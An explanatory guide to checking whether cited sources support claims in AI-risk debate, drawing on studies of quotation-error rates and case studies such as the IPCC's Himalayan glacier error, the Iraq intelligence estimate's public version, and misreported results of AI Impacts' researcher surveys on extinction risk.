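# Checking whether cited AI evaluations and official reports say what citers claim

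## What it means for a source to support a claim, and how often cited sources do not

Checking a citation means reading the source and comparing it with the claim it is cited to support. In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the sources are mostly test reports, tables of scores and the findings of official panels. Readers can seldom repeat the tests or question the panels, so they rely heavily on writers to report the results and findings correctly.

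A cited source can exist and contain the number quoted from it, yet still not support the claim. Suppose a policy brief says that a new AI model "can work on its own for five hours" and cites a report by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The report does give a figure of five hours, but that figure is the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures that length by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model may have taken far less than five hours, and it fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

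### Claims, sources and errors

The sentence in the brief is a citing claim, a statement that a writer or speaker supports by pointing to a source. METR's report is the primary source, the document in which those who made a finding or judgement first set it out. Citing a newspaper article that repeated METR's figure would have been a secondary quotation, which means citing a document for a claim that it only repeats from another document.

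A quotation error is a citation whose source does not support the claim it is cited for. Researchers who count these errors use "quotation" for any statement that relies on a source, with or without quotation marks. They treat misspelled author names and wrong page numbers as a separate, less serious problem.

Quotation errors are classed as major or minor, a distinction that goes back to what was probably the first study of the subject, *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?* (de Lacey, Record and Wade, 1985). An error is major if the writer seriously misrepresents the source or the source does not support the claim at all, and minor if a detail is wrong but the claim stands. Baethge and Jergas (2025) retell an example of each in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. In the major error, some medical writers stated that "immediate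 memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the condition. In the minor error, a writer referred to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) counts a citation error as major if the source fails to substantiate the claim, is unrelated to it, or contradicts it. In one example, a paper reassured readers that its human subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually linked to kidney failure, but it cited a study of rats in which kidney failure persisted after lead levels had returned to normal. The imaginary brief about the five-hour model also contains a major error, because METR's figure does not substantiate any claim about how long the model works.

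Minor errors are harder to grade, because someone has to judge how much of the source's meaning has survived. Mogull classes overgeneralisation as a minor error, and gives the example of a writer who reported no association between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer when the source dealt only with breast cancer. But overgeneralisation can also do great damage. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) describes a short 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital inpatients. By 2017 other publications had cited it more than 600 times, and fewer than a fifth of them mentioned the hospital setting. Writers used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe. Omitting the hospital setting is a major error in this case, because the claim does not hold without it.

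Convention determines whether secondary quotation counts as an error. Baethge and Jergas give three reasons why many researchers count it as one: readers do not find the claim in its original form, the wrong people get credit, and secondary quotations have high error rates. Chen and colleagues add some evidence for the last point. Papers that cited both an original and an intermediary reported the original less faithfully, especially when the intermediary had also reported it unfaithfully.

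### Who writes the documents that people cite about AI

A system card is the report a developer publishes with an AI model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. The developer's own staff write it, so the developer decides which tests to describe and in how much detail. Outside evaluators, such as METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute, write their own reports but usually depend on the developer for access.

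A benchmark table lists the scores of several models on the same set of tasks. Sometimes the people who maintain the tasks compile the table from their own runs. Developers also publish such tables when they launch a model, and the scores may be their own measurements. In official expert reports, the best known of which is the International AI Safety Report, specialists survey the evidence at the request of governments. Most of the figures in these reports come from other people's studies, so a writer who takes a number from one is often quoting secondhand without noticing.

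### Six questions to ask of a citation

The checks fall into an order, roughly from the quickest to the one that needs most knowledge of the field.

1. Does the source exist, and is it the original? A fabricated reference, which is a citation to a document that does not exist, fails here. So does a real news story that stands in for the report behind it.
2. Does the source's wording match the claim? What most needs looking for is a lost caveat, a statement in the source that limits its finding, such as a confidence level, a test condition or a dissent.
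3. What does the source's number measure? The brief about the five-hour model fails on this question and would pass the first.
4. Is the source still current? Its authors may have revised the figure, or the model they tested may no longer be the one in use.
5. Who said it, and with what access? A developer's statement about its own model and an outsider's finding after a short test are different kinds of evidence, even where the wording is identical.
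6. Does the conclusion follow? A writer can report a failed test accurately and still be wrong to infer that the model is safe.

None of these questions settles whether the source itself is right. If a benchmark's answer key is full of mistakes, a writer can copy a score from it faithfully, name the right body and date, and still pass on a worthless number. Baethge and Jergas make the same point about quotations, which can be correct even when the work behind them is invalid. Writers can also miscite a sound source. The opioid letter, for example, may have been right about the inpatients it described. Checking a citation mostly takes the source and some patience, whereas judging the source takes expertise in its methods. Baethge and Jergas report from experience that double-checking quotations is often straightforward.

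### How often medical authors misreport their sources

Almost everything known about how often quotation errors occur comes from medicine. De Lacey and colleagues checked references in six medical journals from January 1984 and found that authors had misquoted the original in 15% of them. Dozens of similar studies followed. Specialists usually sample references from journals in their own field, read each source, and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

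Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 of these studies, covering about 32,000 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong to some degree (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, where the source gives the claim no support, make up 8.0% of all quotations (6.4% to 10.0%), minor errors 7.8% (5.7% to 10.5%), and secondary quotations 5.3%. The parts do not add up to the total because each figure rests on a different set of studies, and the studies did not all classify secondary quotations in the same way.

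Baethge and Jergas plotted error rates against the years in which the quotations appeared and found no change in total, major or minor errors. Their total of 16.9% is lower than the 25.4% that *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported from 28 studies ten years earlier, but the drop comes from a change of denominator.

Most of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of entries in the reference list. But authors cite each entry about 1.6 times on average, and each citation is a separate chance to get the source wrong. The 15 studies Mogull analysed contained 804 errors, which is 24.1% of their 3,337 references but only 14.5% of an estimated 5,535 quotations. In their new review, Baethge and Jergas also divided by quotations. When they recalculated the 28 older studies this way, the error rate was 17.0%, practically the same as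 for all 46 studies.

The correction is weakened because 22 of the 46 studies did not report how many quotations they covered, and Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number from the average. Those 22 studies give a total error rate of 12.7%, while the other 24 give 21.5%. The headline figure combines both groups, so a reader who trusts only the studies with known counts would put the error rate at about one quotation in five.

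Seven studies measured how well the people grading the errors agreed with one another. They used kappa, a statistic on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the average was 0.73, which is good. Agreement was lower for minor errors, with a kappa of only 0.26, in the one study in the 2015 review that gave separate figures for major and minor errors. The rate of major errors is therefore safer to rely on than the rate of minor errors.

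The results also vary widely from study to study, and in the 2025 review nearly all of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, and a rate of major errors from 2% to 26%. They advise against relying on the exact averages.

Some of the spread in error rates probably comes from the choice of journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic papers from almost the same years, which found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. In the two journals that both studies sampled, their rates were close (22.8% against 20.0% in one, and 15.8% against 16.2% in the other). Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for more prestigious journals to have fewer errors, with prestige measured by impact factor, which reflects how often other papers cite a journal.

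Mogull found errors in 14.5% of quotations, the lowest total of any large review. His review and Baethge and Jergas's both count errors per quotation, so the denominator does not explain the difference between their totals. Mogull excluded secondary quotations where he could and reported them separately, at 10.4%, reasoning that a claim taken from a review article may still be true. He also included only studies of original research articles in journals meant to represent medicine or one of its specialties. The two reviews' confidence intervals overlap widely. Mogull's lower total does not mean fewer serious errors, since 521 of his 804 errors were major, or about 9.4% of all quotations.

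| Review | Studies | Errors counted per | Secondary quotations | Total errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 | mostly reference | included | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull | 15 | quotation | mostly separate | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 | quotation | included | 16.9% | 8.0% |

Mogull suspects that his figure is slightly too high, because some of the original researchers recorded only the worst case when a paper cited a reference several times. Baethge and Jergas think theirs is more likely too low, because many researchers stopped at the first error they found in a quotation. They also concede that there is little firm evidence on how much harm the errors do. In earlier work summarised in their 2025 review, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the message of the citing paper, 74% moderately important and 5% negligible.

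For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) sent researchers a real passage citing their work and asked whether the citation was appropriate. Of the 2,648 who answered, 16.6% disagreed that it was. Asked whether their article supported the statement, 6.5% said it was unrelated and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. Together that is 8.1%, almost exactly the rate of major citation errors in medicine, which was measured by a different method. Only about 2% of the people invited replied, which Wakeling and colleagues attribute largely to spam filters, and authors may judge citations of their own work too harshly. But many were lenient, since 43.7% of those who thought the citation oversimplified their article still considered it appropriate.

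The journal Science soon misreported the survey. The headline of its article *‘Lazy’ authors?* (2025) gave one in six as the share of scientific papers that mischaracterise work they cite, but Wakeling and colleagues had found that share among citations, not papers. The mistake made the problem look far smaller than it is. If one citation in six is inappropriate and a paper has 34 references, a typical number in the social sciences, then on the simplest assumptions only about one paper in 500 would be free of such errors.

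### Whether medicine's rate applies to writing about AI

If a report on AI risk cites sources in 60 places and its author is as careful as the average medical author, about ten of those citations would be wrong, including about five with major errors. Based on the range that Baethge and Jergas give for a new study, the report could have anywhere from 3 to 28 errors, and from 1 to 16 major ones. If 60 is instead the number of entries in the reference list, and the author cites each entry as often as medical authors do, the report contains about 94 citations and the expected number of errors rises to about 16.

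All of this assumes that the medical rate carries over, and nobody has shown that it does. The limited evidence from other disciplines suggests that medicine is not unusual. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found errors in 25%. Chen and colleagues mention a study of leading psychology journals in which about 19% of 3,347 citing claims left out crucial nuances or entirely misrepresented the earlier research. The survey by Wakeling and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between disciplines. Engineering, technology and applied sciences had the highest rate, 20.4%, but only 98 respondents came from those fields, too few to say much about AI.

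No measured rate of quotation errors has turned up for AI papers, system cards and evaluation reports. Researchers in computing have so far counted faulty or non-existent references instead. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, sorted 828 reference entries by type and put 225 of them in a class of author-name errors that includes possible fabrications. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) examined four major conferences and found at least one non-existent reference in every set of 2025 proceedings, with up to 6% of papers affected at some venues. Those figures concern whether the source exists, and a paper with a flawless reference list could still misreport every source on it.

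Policy writing is probably closer than medical journals to the way people argue about AI risk. In one of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled, reviewers checked 236 factual statements from ten British policy documents on mental health against the sources cited for them. The reviewers judged 19.1% of the statements to be major errors and 21.2% minor ones, about 40% in all. Ten documents on one subject in one country are limited evidence, and the researchers warn against comparing the result directly with medical journals, because policy writers cite a wider range of material and they had to adapt the method for it. Baethge and Jergas advise authors never to quote from abstracts, and this study's own abstract contained an error in its results, which the journal corrected in *Correction to: The accuracy and accessibility of cited evidence* (2019).

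Citations in writing about AI could be more or less accurate than those in medicine. Chen and colleagues used software to score how closely about 13 million pairs of citing and cited sentences matched. They found that authors were more faithful to work that was recent, free to read, or in their own field. Most reports on AI models are recent and free. But many of the people who cite them in policy briefs, news articles and speeches do not work in the field, and some now draft with language models, which also make citation errors. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate is among the last to be largely unaffected by such tools.

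## Tracing a claim back to its original source

A writer who quotes a finding secondhand may be several documents away from the original source. Those documents form a citation chain, in which each cites the one before it for the same claim. Any writer in the chain can change the claim, and a reader who opens only the last document can't see what changed.

### How to follow a chain

1. Open the cited document itself, in the edition the writer cites, and not a summary of it. If no search turns it up, the reference may have a wrong year or title, or it may be a fabrication of the kind that language models produce.
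2. Find the passage. Search for the number first and then for unusual words from the claim. If only half of the claim is there, the writer took the other half from somewhere else.
3. Decide whether the authors are reporting their own finding. If they are, they normally explain nearby how they measured, counted or asked. A footnote, an "according to" or a bare figure with no method suggests that they borrowed it.
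4. If they borrowed it, open the document they cite and start again. Stop at the people who ran the test or made the judgement. Sometimes the trail stops earlier, at an unpublished paper or an interview nobody recorded, and then the claim has no better support than that.
5. Copy out the claim word for word at each link and compare the versions. Look for changes in the number, the date, the group of people or things it covers, the degree of certainty, and the person or body that gets the credit.

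The last step catches errors that look plausible. The British botanist David Bellamy wrote to the magazine New Scientist that 555 of the 625 glaciers observed by the World Glacier Monitoring Service had been growing since 1980. According to the environmental news site Grist, the journalist George Monbiot traced the figure through a website and a magazine to the Science and Environmental Policy Project, an organisation run by the climate sceptic Fred Singer. DeSmog's *David Bellamy's glacier growing myth finally put to rest* (2008) quotes the organisation's commentary, which gives the figure as 55 percent. Bellamy had mistyped "55%" as "555", which changed a small majority of the glaciers to almost nine in ten.

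A change in the group that a number covers is harder to spot. In 2025, media outlets and commentators cited an MIT report for the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects fail. The podcaster Robert Wiblin checked the report and found that 80% of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of the 20% that had, a quarter reported success within six months, by a demanding standard. That quarter is 5% of all the companies surveyed, so the other 95% is probably the source of the claim, and it consists mostly of companies that never ran a pilot.

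### When ten citations are one piece of evidence

Tracing also shows how many separate findings stand behind a claim. Suppose that ten writers report the same test result for an AI model, and that their documents are related like this:

```
one test report
└── news article
    ├── newsletter
    │   ├── policy brief
    │   └── blog post
    ├── opinion column
    │   ├── speech
    │   └── parliamentary question
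    └── podcast
        ├── book chapter
        └── conference talk
```

All ten writers depend on one measurement, so they are all wrong if the testers made a mistake or if the journalist misread a correct test report.

A writer who cites a test adds evidence only by checking something, for instance by rerunning the test or going through the data. Suppose a tester is twice as likely to report a result if it is true as if it is false. If ten testers work independently and all report the result, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 2 ten times, or by 1,024. If ten writers copy one tester, the odds are still only multiplied by 2, because the writers would have copied a false result just as readily.

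Researchers can create the same illusion among themselves. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) studied one belief about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis: that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief, mapped the 675 citations among them, and analysed the map using graph theory and social network analysis. Because each citation leads on to others, they formed 220,553 separate paths supporting the belief.

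Greenberg describes three ways in which citation alone gave the belief authority. In citation bias, authors cited papers that supported the belief but did not cite those that refuted or weakened it. In amplification, papers with no data on the question cited earlier ones, which increased the apparent support. Invention includes cases where authors cited a hypothesis as established fact. Greenberg also obtained the text of grants from the US National Institutes of Health through a freedom of information request and found the same distortions there, sometimes as part of the case for funding.

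The original findings were also less independent than they looked. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog on academic publishing, notes that four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory, and that two of them used the same data without citing each other. The post also misreports the study it praises by describing the patients as having Alzheimer's disease.

Greenberg's results show that the number of papers supporting a belief can grow for years without any new data. He studied only one belief, so we can't tell from his results how often this happens.

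### The glaciers that were to disappear by 2035

One of the best-documented citation chains ends in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The report's volume on the impacts of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others, and rated the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" as very high. The next sentence projected that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The volume cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF for all of these claims.

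Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins point out in Yale Climate Connections (2010) that the 500,000 figure is not in the WWF report. The year 2035 is, but the report attributes that forecast to a 1999 report by a working group of the International Commission for Snow and Ice, and refers to New Scientist in the same paragraph. Skeptical Science's *Himalayan glaciers* reproduces the passage.

The journalist Fred Pearce wrote the New Scientist story after interviewing the chairman of that working group, the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain. According to Pearce's later account, Hasnain said that glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas could disappear by 2035. By 2007, the forecast covered the whole range.

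The forecast appeared to come from an international scientific commission, but it goes back to a remark to a journalist. Hasnain's report to the commission was never published, and Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, found that it neither gives a date for the glaciers' disappearance nor compares them with glaciers elsewhere. The remark is also in dispute. Connor (2010), in *A distraction of Himalayan proportions*, reports that Hasnain has since told Pearce that it was "speculative", while according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?* he denies having put forward the date. He added that he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier and had not asked for a correction because it was not in a scientific journal.

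The sentence about area comes from a different source, a 1996 paper by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov. He forecast that all the glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. Someone applied his forecast to the Himalayan glaciers, which cover only about 33,000 square kilometres, and changed the year to 2035.

Both claims appear together, with both changes already made, in an April 1999 article by Mridula Chettri in the Indian environmental magazine Down to Earth. The IPCC's wording is almost identical to hers, and its table of glaciers repeats an arithmetical error from her table. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, which is 121 years, but both tables divide by 21 and so give 135 metres a year instead of 23. WWF had divided correctly. Two people are unlikely to have made this error separately, and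 Banerjee and Collins conclude that the IPCC copied from the magazine and cited WWF by mistake.

The IPCC's published reviewer comments suggest how the wrong citation got there. A reviewer of the second draft complained that the section had only one reference. The writing team replied "More references added", and the WWF report appeared in the final version. Banerjee and Collins say they are speculating when they suggest that an author had pasted in the magazine's text as working notes and that a colleague later attached the nearest available source.

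Reviewers also questioned the passage itself. David Saltz pointed out that the glaciers could not both disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres, and the Japanese government questioned the stated likelihood in two comments. Another reviewer noted that the table listed only Himalayan glaciers and so could not show that they were receding faster than glaciers elsewhere. In response to eight of the sixteen comments on the section, the writing team said it had revised the text, but in five of those cases the text did not change.

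Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, began looking into the claim in November 2009, when glaciologists were discussing a new study of the Himalayas. According to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010), he looked up the sources behind the IPCC's statement and found the New Scientist story and Kotlyakov's paper. Cogley and colleagues also tested the forecast against measurements and found that, to vanish by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had since 1960.

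Connor recalls that the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, at first dismissed critics as "voodoo scientists". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted in a statement that the passage relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence. The statement did not quote the error. Weeks later, readers could still download the section with no warning about the paragraph.

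The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures that year. It recommended that review editors make sure authors adequately address reviewers' comments, and that the IPCC tighten its rules on sources that have not been peer reviewed. Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”* reports that the IPCC's next assessment projected Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 with 1.8°C of warming and by 68% with 3.7°C.

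Accounts of the affair contradict one another, and several contain the same kind of error. Cogley and colleagues trace the 2035 sentence to the WWF report, as the IPCC's citation suggests, and do not mention Down to Earth. The matching words and shared arithmetic error favour Banerjee and Collins on this point. Connor blames the division by 21 on someone within the IPCC, although it had appeared in Down to Earth eight years earlier. The Daily Mail blamed WWF, whose figure was right. Christopher Field, who had taken over the working group on impacts, told MIT Technology Review that New Scientist was one of the sources but Kotlyakov's paper was not. He may well be right, since an author who copied from Down to Earth would not have needed to read the paper.

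The same article says the claim went unchallenged in review, but the published comments contradict this. Writers also disagree about who found the error. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, credits Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on a different volume of the IPCC report. Kaser says he wrote to a lead author, Dr Lal, before publication, but Lal says he never received the letter. Both statements come from a Daily Mail article quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010).

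### A report that the IAEA said it never wrote

The IPCC's readers had a document to open, but sometimes a citer refers to a report that readers can't find. On 7 September 2002, when President George W. Bush met the British prime minister, Tony Blair, at Camp David, a reporter asked Bush for new evidence that Iraq had nuclear weapons capabilities. The White House transcript, *President Bush, Prime Minister Blair Discuss Keeping the Peace* (2002), records his reply that after Iraq denied access to inspectors, "a report came out of the Atomic -- the IAEA" that the Iraqis were "six months away from developing a weapon". He then said, "I don't know what more evidence we need."

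When a report has no title or date, anyone can ask the body that supposedly issued it. Joseph Curl did this for *Agency Disavows Report on Iraq Arms* (Washington Times, 2002), asking the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had assessed Iraq's nuclear programme for the United Nations, about a report attributed to it. "There's never been a report like that issued from this agency," said Mark Gwozdecky, its chief spokesman.

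The White House replied that Bush had meant 1991. Scott McClellan, the deputy press secretary, said that a report from that year had put Iraq "about six months away". Gwozdecky answered that the IAEA had issued no such report in 1991 either. McClellan then pointed to two newspaper articles from July of that year, one in the London Times and one in the New York Times.

Neither article cites an IAEA report. The first quotes Jay Davis, an American expert working for a UN commission, as saying that Iraq had been six months away from producing enriched uranium on a large scale at two plants. The second describes an enrichment plant that was about six months from becoming operational. A country that has just started producing enriched uranium still has to make enough for a bomb and build a working device. The president's answer, however, referred to a weapon instead of a uranium plant and attributed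 one expert's finding to an agency report.

The year Bush meant is less clear than most accounts suggest. He spoke of the time when inspectors "first went into Iraq", which fits 1991, but also of their being "finally denied access", which fits 1998. Many news organisations, including the Washington Times, took him to mean 1998, and the White House did not ask that paper for a correction. If he did mean 1998, the claim is further from the record, because in October of that year the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no indications that Iraq still had any practically significant capability to produce material for nuclear weapons.

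Blair also cited an IAEA report from "this morning" on activity at former Iraqi nuclear sites. According to Curl, the IAEA said that this report did not exist either. The IAEA is an interested party, but the White House could have refuted its denial about 1991 by producing the document, and it offered newspaper articles instead.

### "Half of AI researchers"

A survey result from 2022 is among the most widely repeated in debates about AI risk. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times opinion article, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that a survey had asked "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" about AI risk. They said half of those surveyed thought it at least 10% likely that future AI systems would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The physicist Max Tegmark put it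 more briefly in Time magazine, writing that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will drive humans extinct.

The primary source is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

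Three of its questions bear on the claim. For the first, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, only some respondents had to estimate how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. For the third, others had to estimate the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

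AI Impacts does not say on its results page how many people answered each question. Mathias Sundin gives the numbers in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the website Warp News.

| Question in the 2022 survey | People who answered | Median answer | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | not given |
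| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% (81 people) |

The "half" figure is therefore real, but it comes from 162 people, not over 700. Harari and colleagues combined the size of the whole survey with the answer to its third question and left out the words about inability to control AI. Without those words, their sentence describes the second question, which had a median answer of 5%, meaning that at least half of those who answered it gave 5% or less. Tegmark's version also drops disempowerment, leaving extinction as the only outcome. Publishing at a machine learning conference also does not make someone a top academic or a researcher behind a leading company.

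The third question describes one specific way the outcome in the second could happen, so its probability should be no higher, but its median was twice as high. AI Impacts notes this and suggests that the gap could be noise, since different random groups answered the two questions, or that people may have found the more specific story easier to believe. With 162 randomly chosen respondents, the usual margin of error on a share of 50% is about 8 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for the researchers who ignored the invitation.

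Sundin's fact-check contains a serious error. He divides 162 by the 4,271 people invited and calls the result, 4%, the question's response rate. But AI Impacts showed the question to only a random subset of respondents, as its results page explains. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in the similar 2023 survey, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Showing a question to fewer people makes the result less precise, but does not bias it the way mass refusal to answer could.

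Writers can more safely cite the figure from the broadest question. Of the 559 people who answered it, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while a quarter gave it a 0% chance. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, published on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the 48% and quotes the survey's wording for the outcome. But it attributes the figure to "738 attendees" of the two conferences, although AI Impacts had selected authors and only 559 of the 738 answered the question.

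A newer survey is now a better source for the claim. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Citing that range is more accurate than saying "half". The median estimate was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other.

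People who fear AI may have been keener to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, received an invitation and ignored it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract people who have less email to answer or want to make their voices heard. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the 5% median, though we still don't know what the 85% who did not respond would have answered.

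The surveys are also not fully independent. Grace led all of them, with nearly the same questions and much the same way of recruiting people, so a flaw in the wording would recur in each one. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in the first survey, in 2016. AI Impacts mentions a survey by other researchers, Zhang and colleagues, who asked a similar but not identical question and got a median of 2%.

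AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has a headline that calls the researchers' outlook "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It gives no probability of extinction, so a writer who wants one has to consult the detailed results. It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but a few lines later it lists the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

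## Comparing the claim with the source's own wording

Once a reader has found the original document, the next step is to compare the citing claim word by word with the passage it relies on. The changes that matter are often small, such as dropping a "probably", replacing "may" with "will", or leaving out an "if" clause.

In an invented example, testers write, "With the safeguards switched off, the model may give novices a small uplift on two of the five steps we tested. We have low confidence in this result, and one reviewer disagreed with it." Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with access to an AI model than with other means, such as internet search. A newspaper then reports that testers found the model "helps people make biological weapons".

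| What to compare | Testers | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | novices | people |
| Scope | two of five steps | the whole task |
| Strength of the verb | "may give" | "helps" |
| Stated confidence | low | none given |
| Conditions | safeguards switched off | none given |
| Dissent | one reviewer | none mentioned |

All six differences make the model look more dangerous, but citers also weaken claims, so checkers can also look for a "could" or "might" that the citer added. They also need to read the sentences before and after the passage, because writers often put a condition in the sentence before the finding.

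A claim that matches a document's summary may still be wrong about the document. Details about weak evidence, odd test conditions and disagreement are easy to cut from a summary because the main point seems to hold without them, so the reader also has to check the body and the footnotes.

### The 2002 Estimate on Iraq and its public version

Congress was due to vote in October 2002 on going to war with Iraq. In September, senators on the Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement by the US intelligence agencies. These estimates commonly take months, but the agencies finished this one in weeks. One week before the vote, the CIA released an unclassified version, usually called the white paper.

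At the time, the public could read only the white paper. The government declassified the Estimate's main findings in July 2003, after the invasion. A further release in June 2004 had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents. The main findings were enough for Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller to compare the two documents in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* also prints passages from both versions, taken from a Senate investigation.

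| Topic | Classified Estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Weapons in hand | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" | the same words |
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have" one this decade | the same words |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including" the same four |
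| Chemical stocks | "little specific information"; probably at least 100 metric tons and "possibly as much as 500" | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" agents | the same without "We judge that", and with "potentially against the U.S. homeland" added |

The Carnegie Endowment counted five key findings that lost the words "we judge" or "we assess". Cutting "we judge" from "We judge that Iraq has continued its programs" turns a statement about what the agencies believed into one that is true only if Iraq had continued its programs. The Senate committee found that such cuts had turned many sentences into "statements of fact rather than assessments", according to a passage quoted by Global Policy Forum.

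Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they made the change "purely for stylistic reasons", because they had expected the white paper to represent the whole government's view and "we" no longer fitted. That explains why they dropped "we" but not why they dropped "judge", since they could have written "US intelligence agencies judge".

Some of the overconfidence was already in the classified Estimate. Both it and the white paper state flatly that Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons. In the Estimate, that statement follows a sentence beginning "We judge", which doesn't grammatically apply to it, though a generous reader might take it that way. The white paper also kept the "probably" about a nuclear weapon. A writer who quoted the white paper's statement about chemical and biological weapons would have matched the classified text exactly, but the statement was wrong.

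In its sentence on chemical stocks, the white paper dropped the Estimate's opening admission that the agencies had little specific information. It also replaced a range from 100 to possibly 500 metric tons with "a few hundred", a phrase few people would use for 100. But it left out the Estimate's remark that Iraq had added much of the stock in the last year, a detail that would have made the threat look more urgent.

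The dissents are harder to find by comparing sentences, because the Estimate puts some of them in footnotes. Whole agencies had dissented, but the white paper attributed disputed findings to "most analysts", so a reader would have pictured a few individuals disagreeing. Among the dissenters, the Carnegie Endowment names the Department of Energy, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau, which objected at length to the findings on Iraq's nuclear programme and its attempts to buy aluminium tubes. The white paper explained only once why "some" analysts disagreed.

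One footnote left out of the white paper concerned drones. The Estimate said Iraq was developing unmanned aircraft "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", but the Air Force's director for intelligence disagreed. According to the Senate committee, the Air Force had primary responsibility for technical analysis of drones. President Bush cited the danger of Iraqi drones in a televised speech that October, and anyone who checked his claim against the white paper would not have learned of the Air Force's dissent.

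The white paper also omitted the Estimate's box giving the agencies' confidence in their key judgements. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. They thought he was unlikely to take such risks unless he feared that his regime was about to be attacked. The white paper left out these judgements too, though they were relevant to readers deciding whether to support such an attack.

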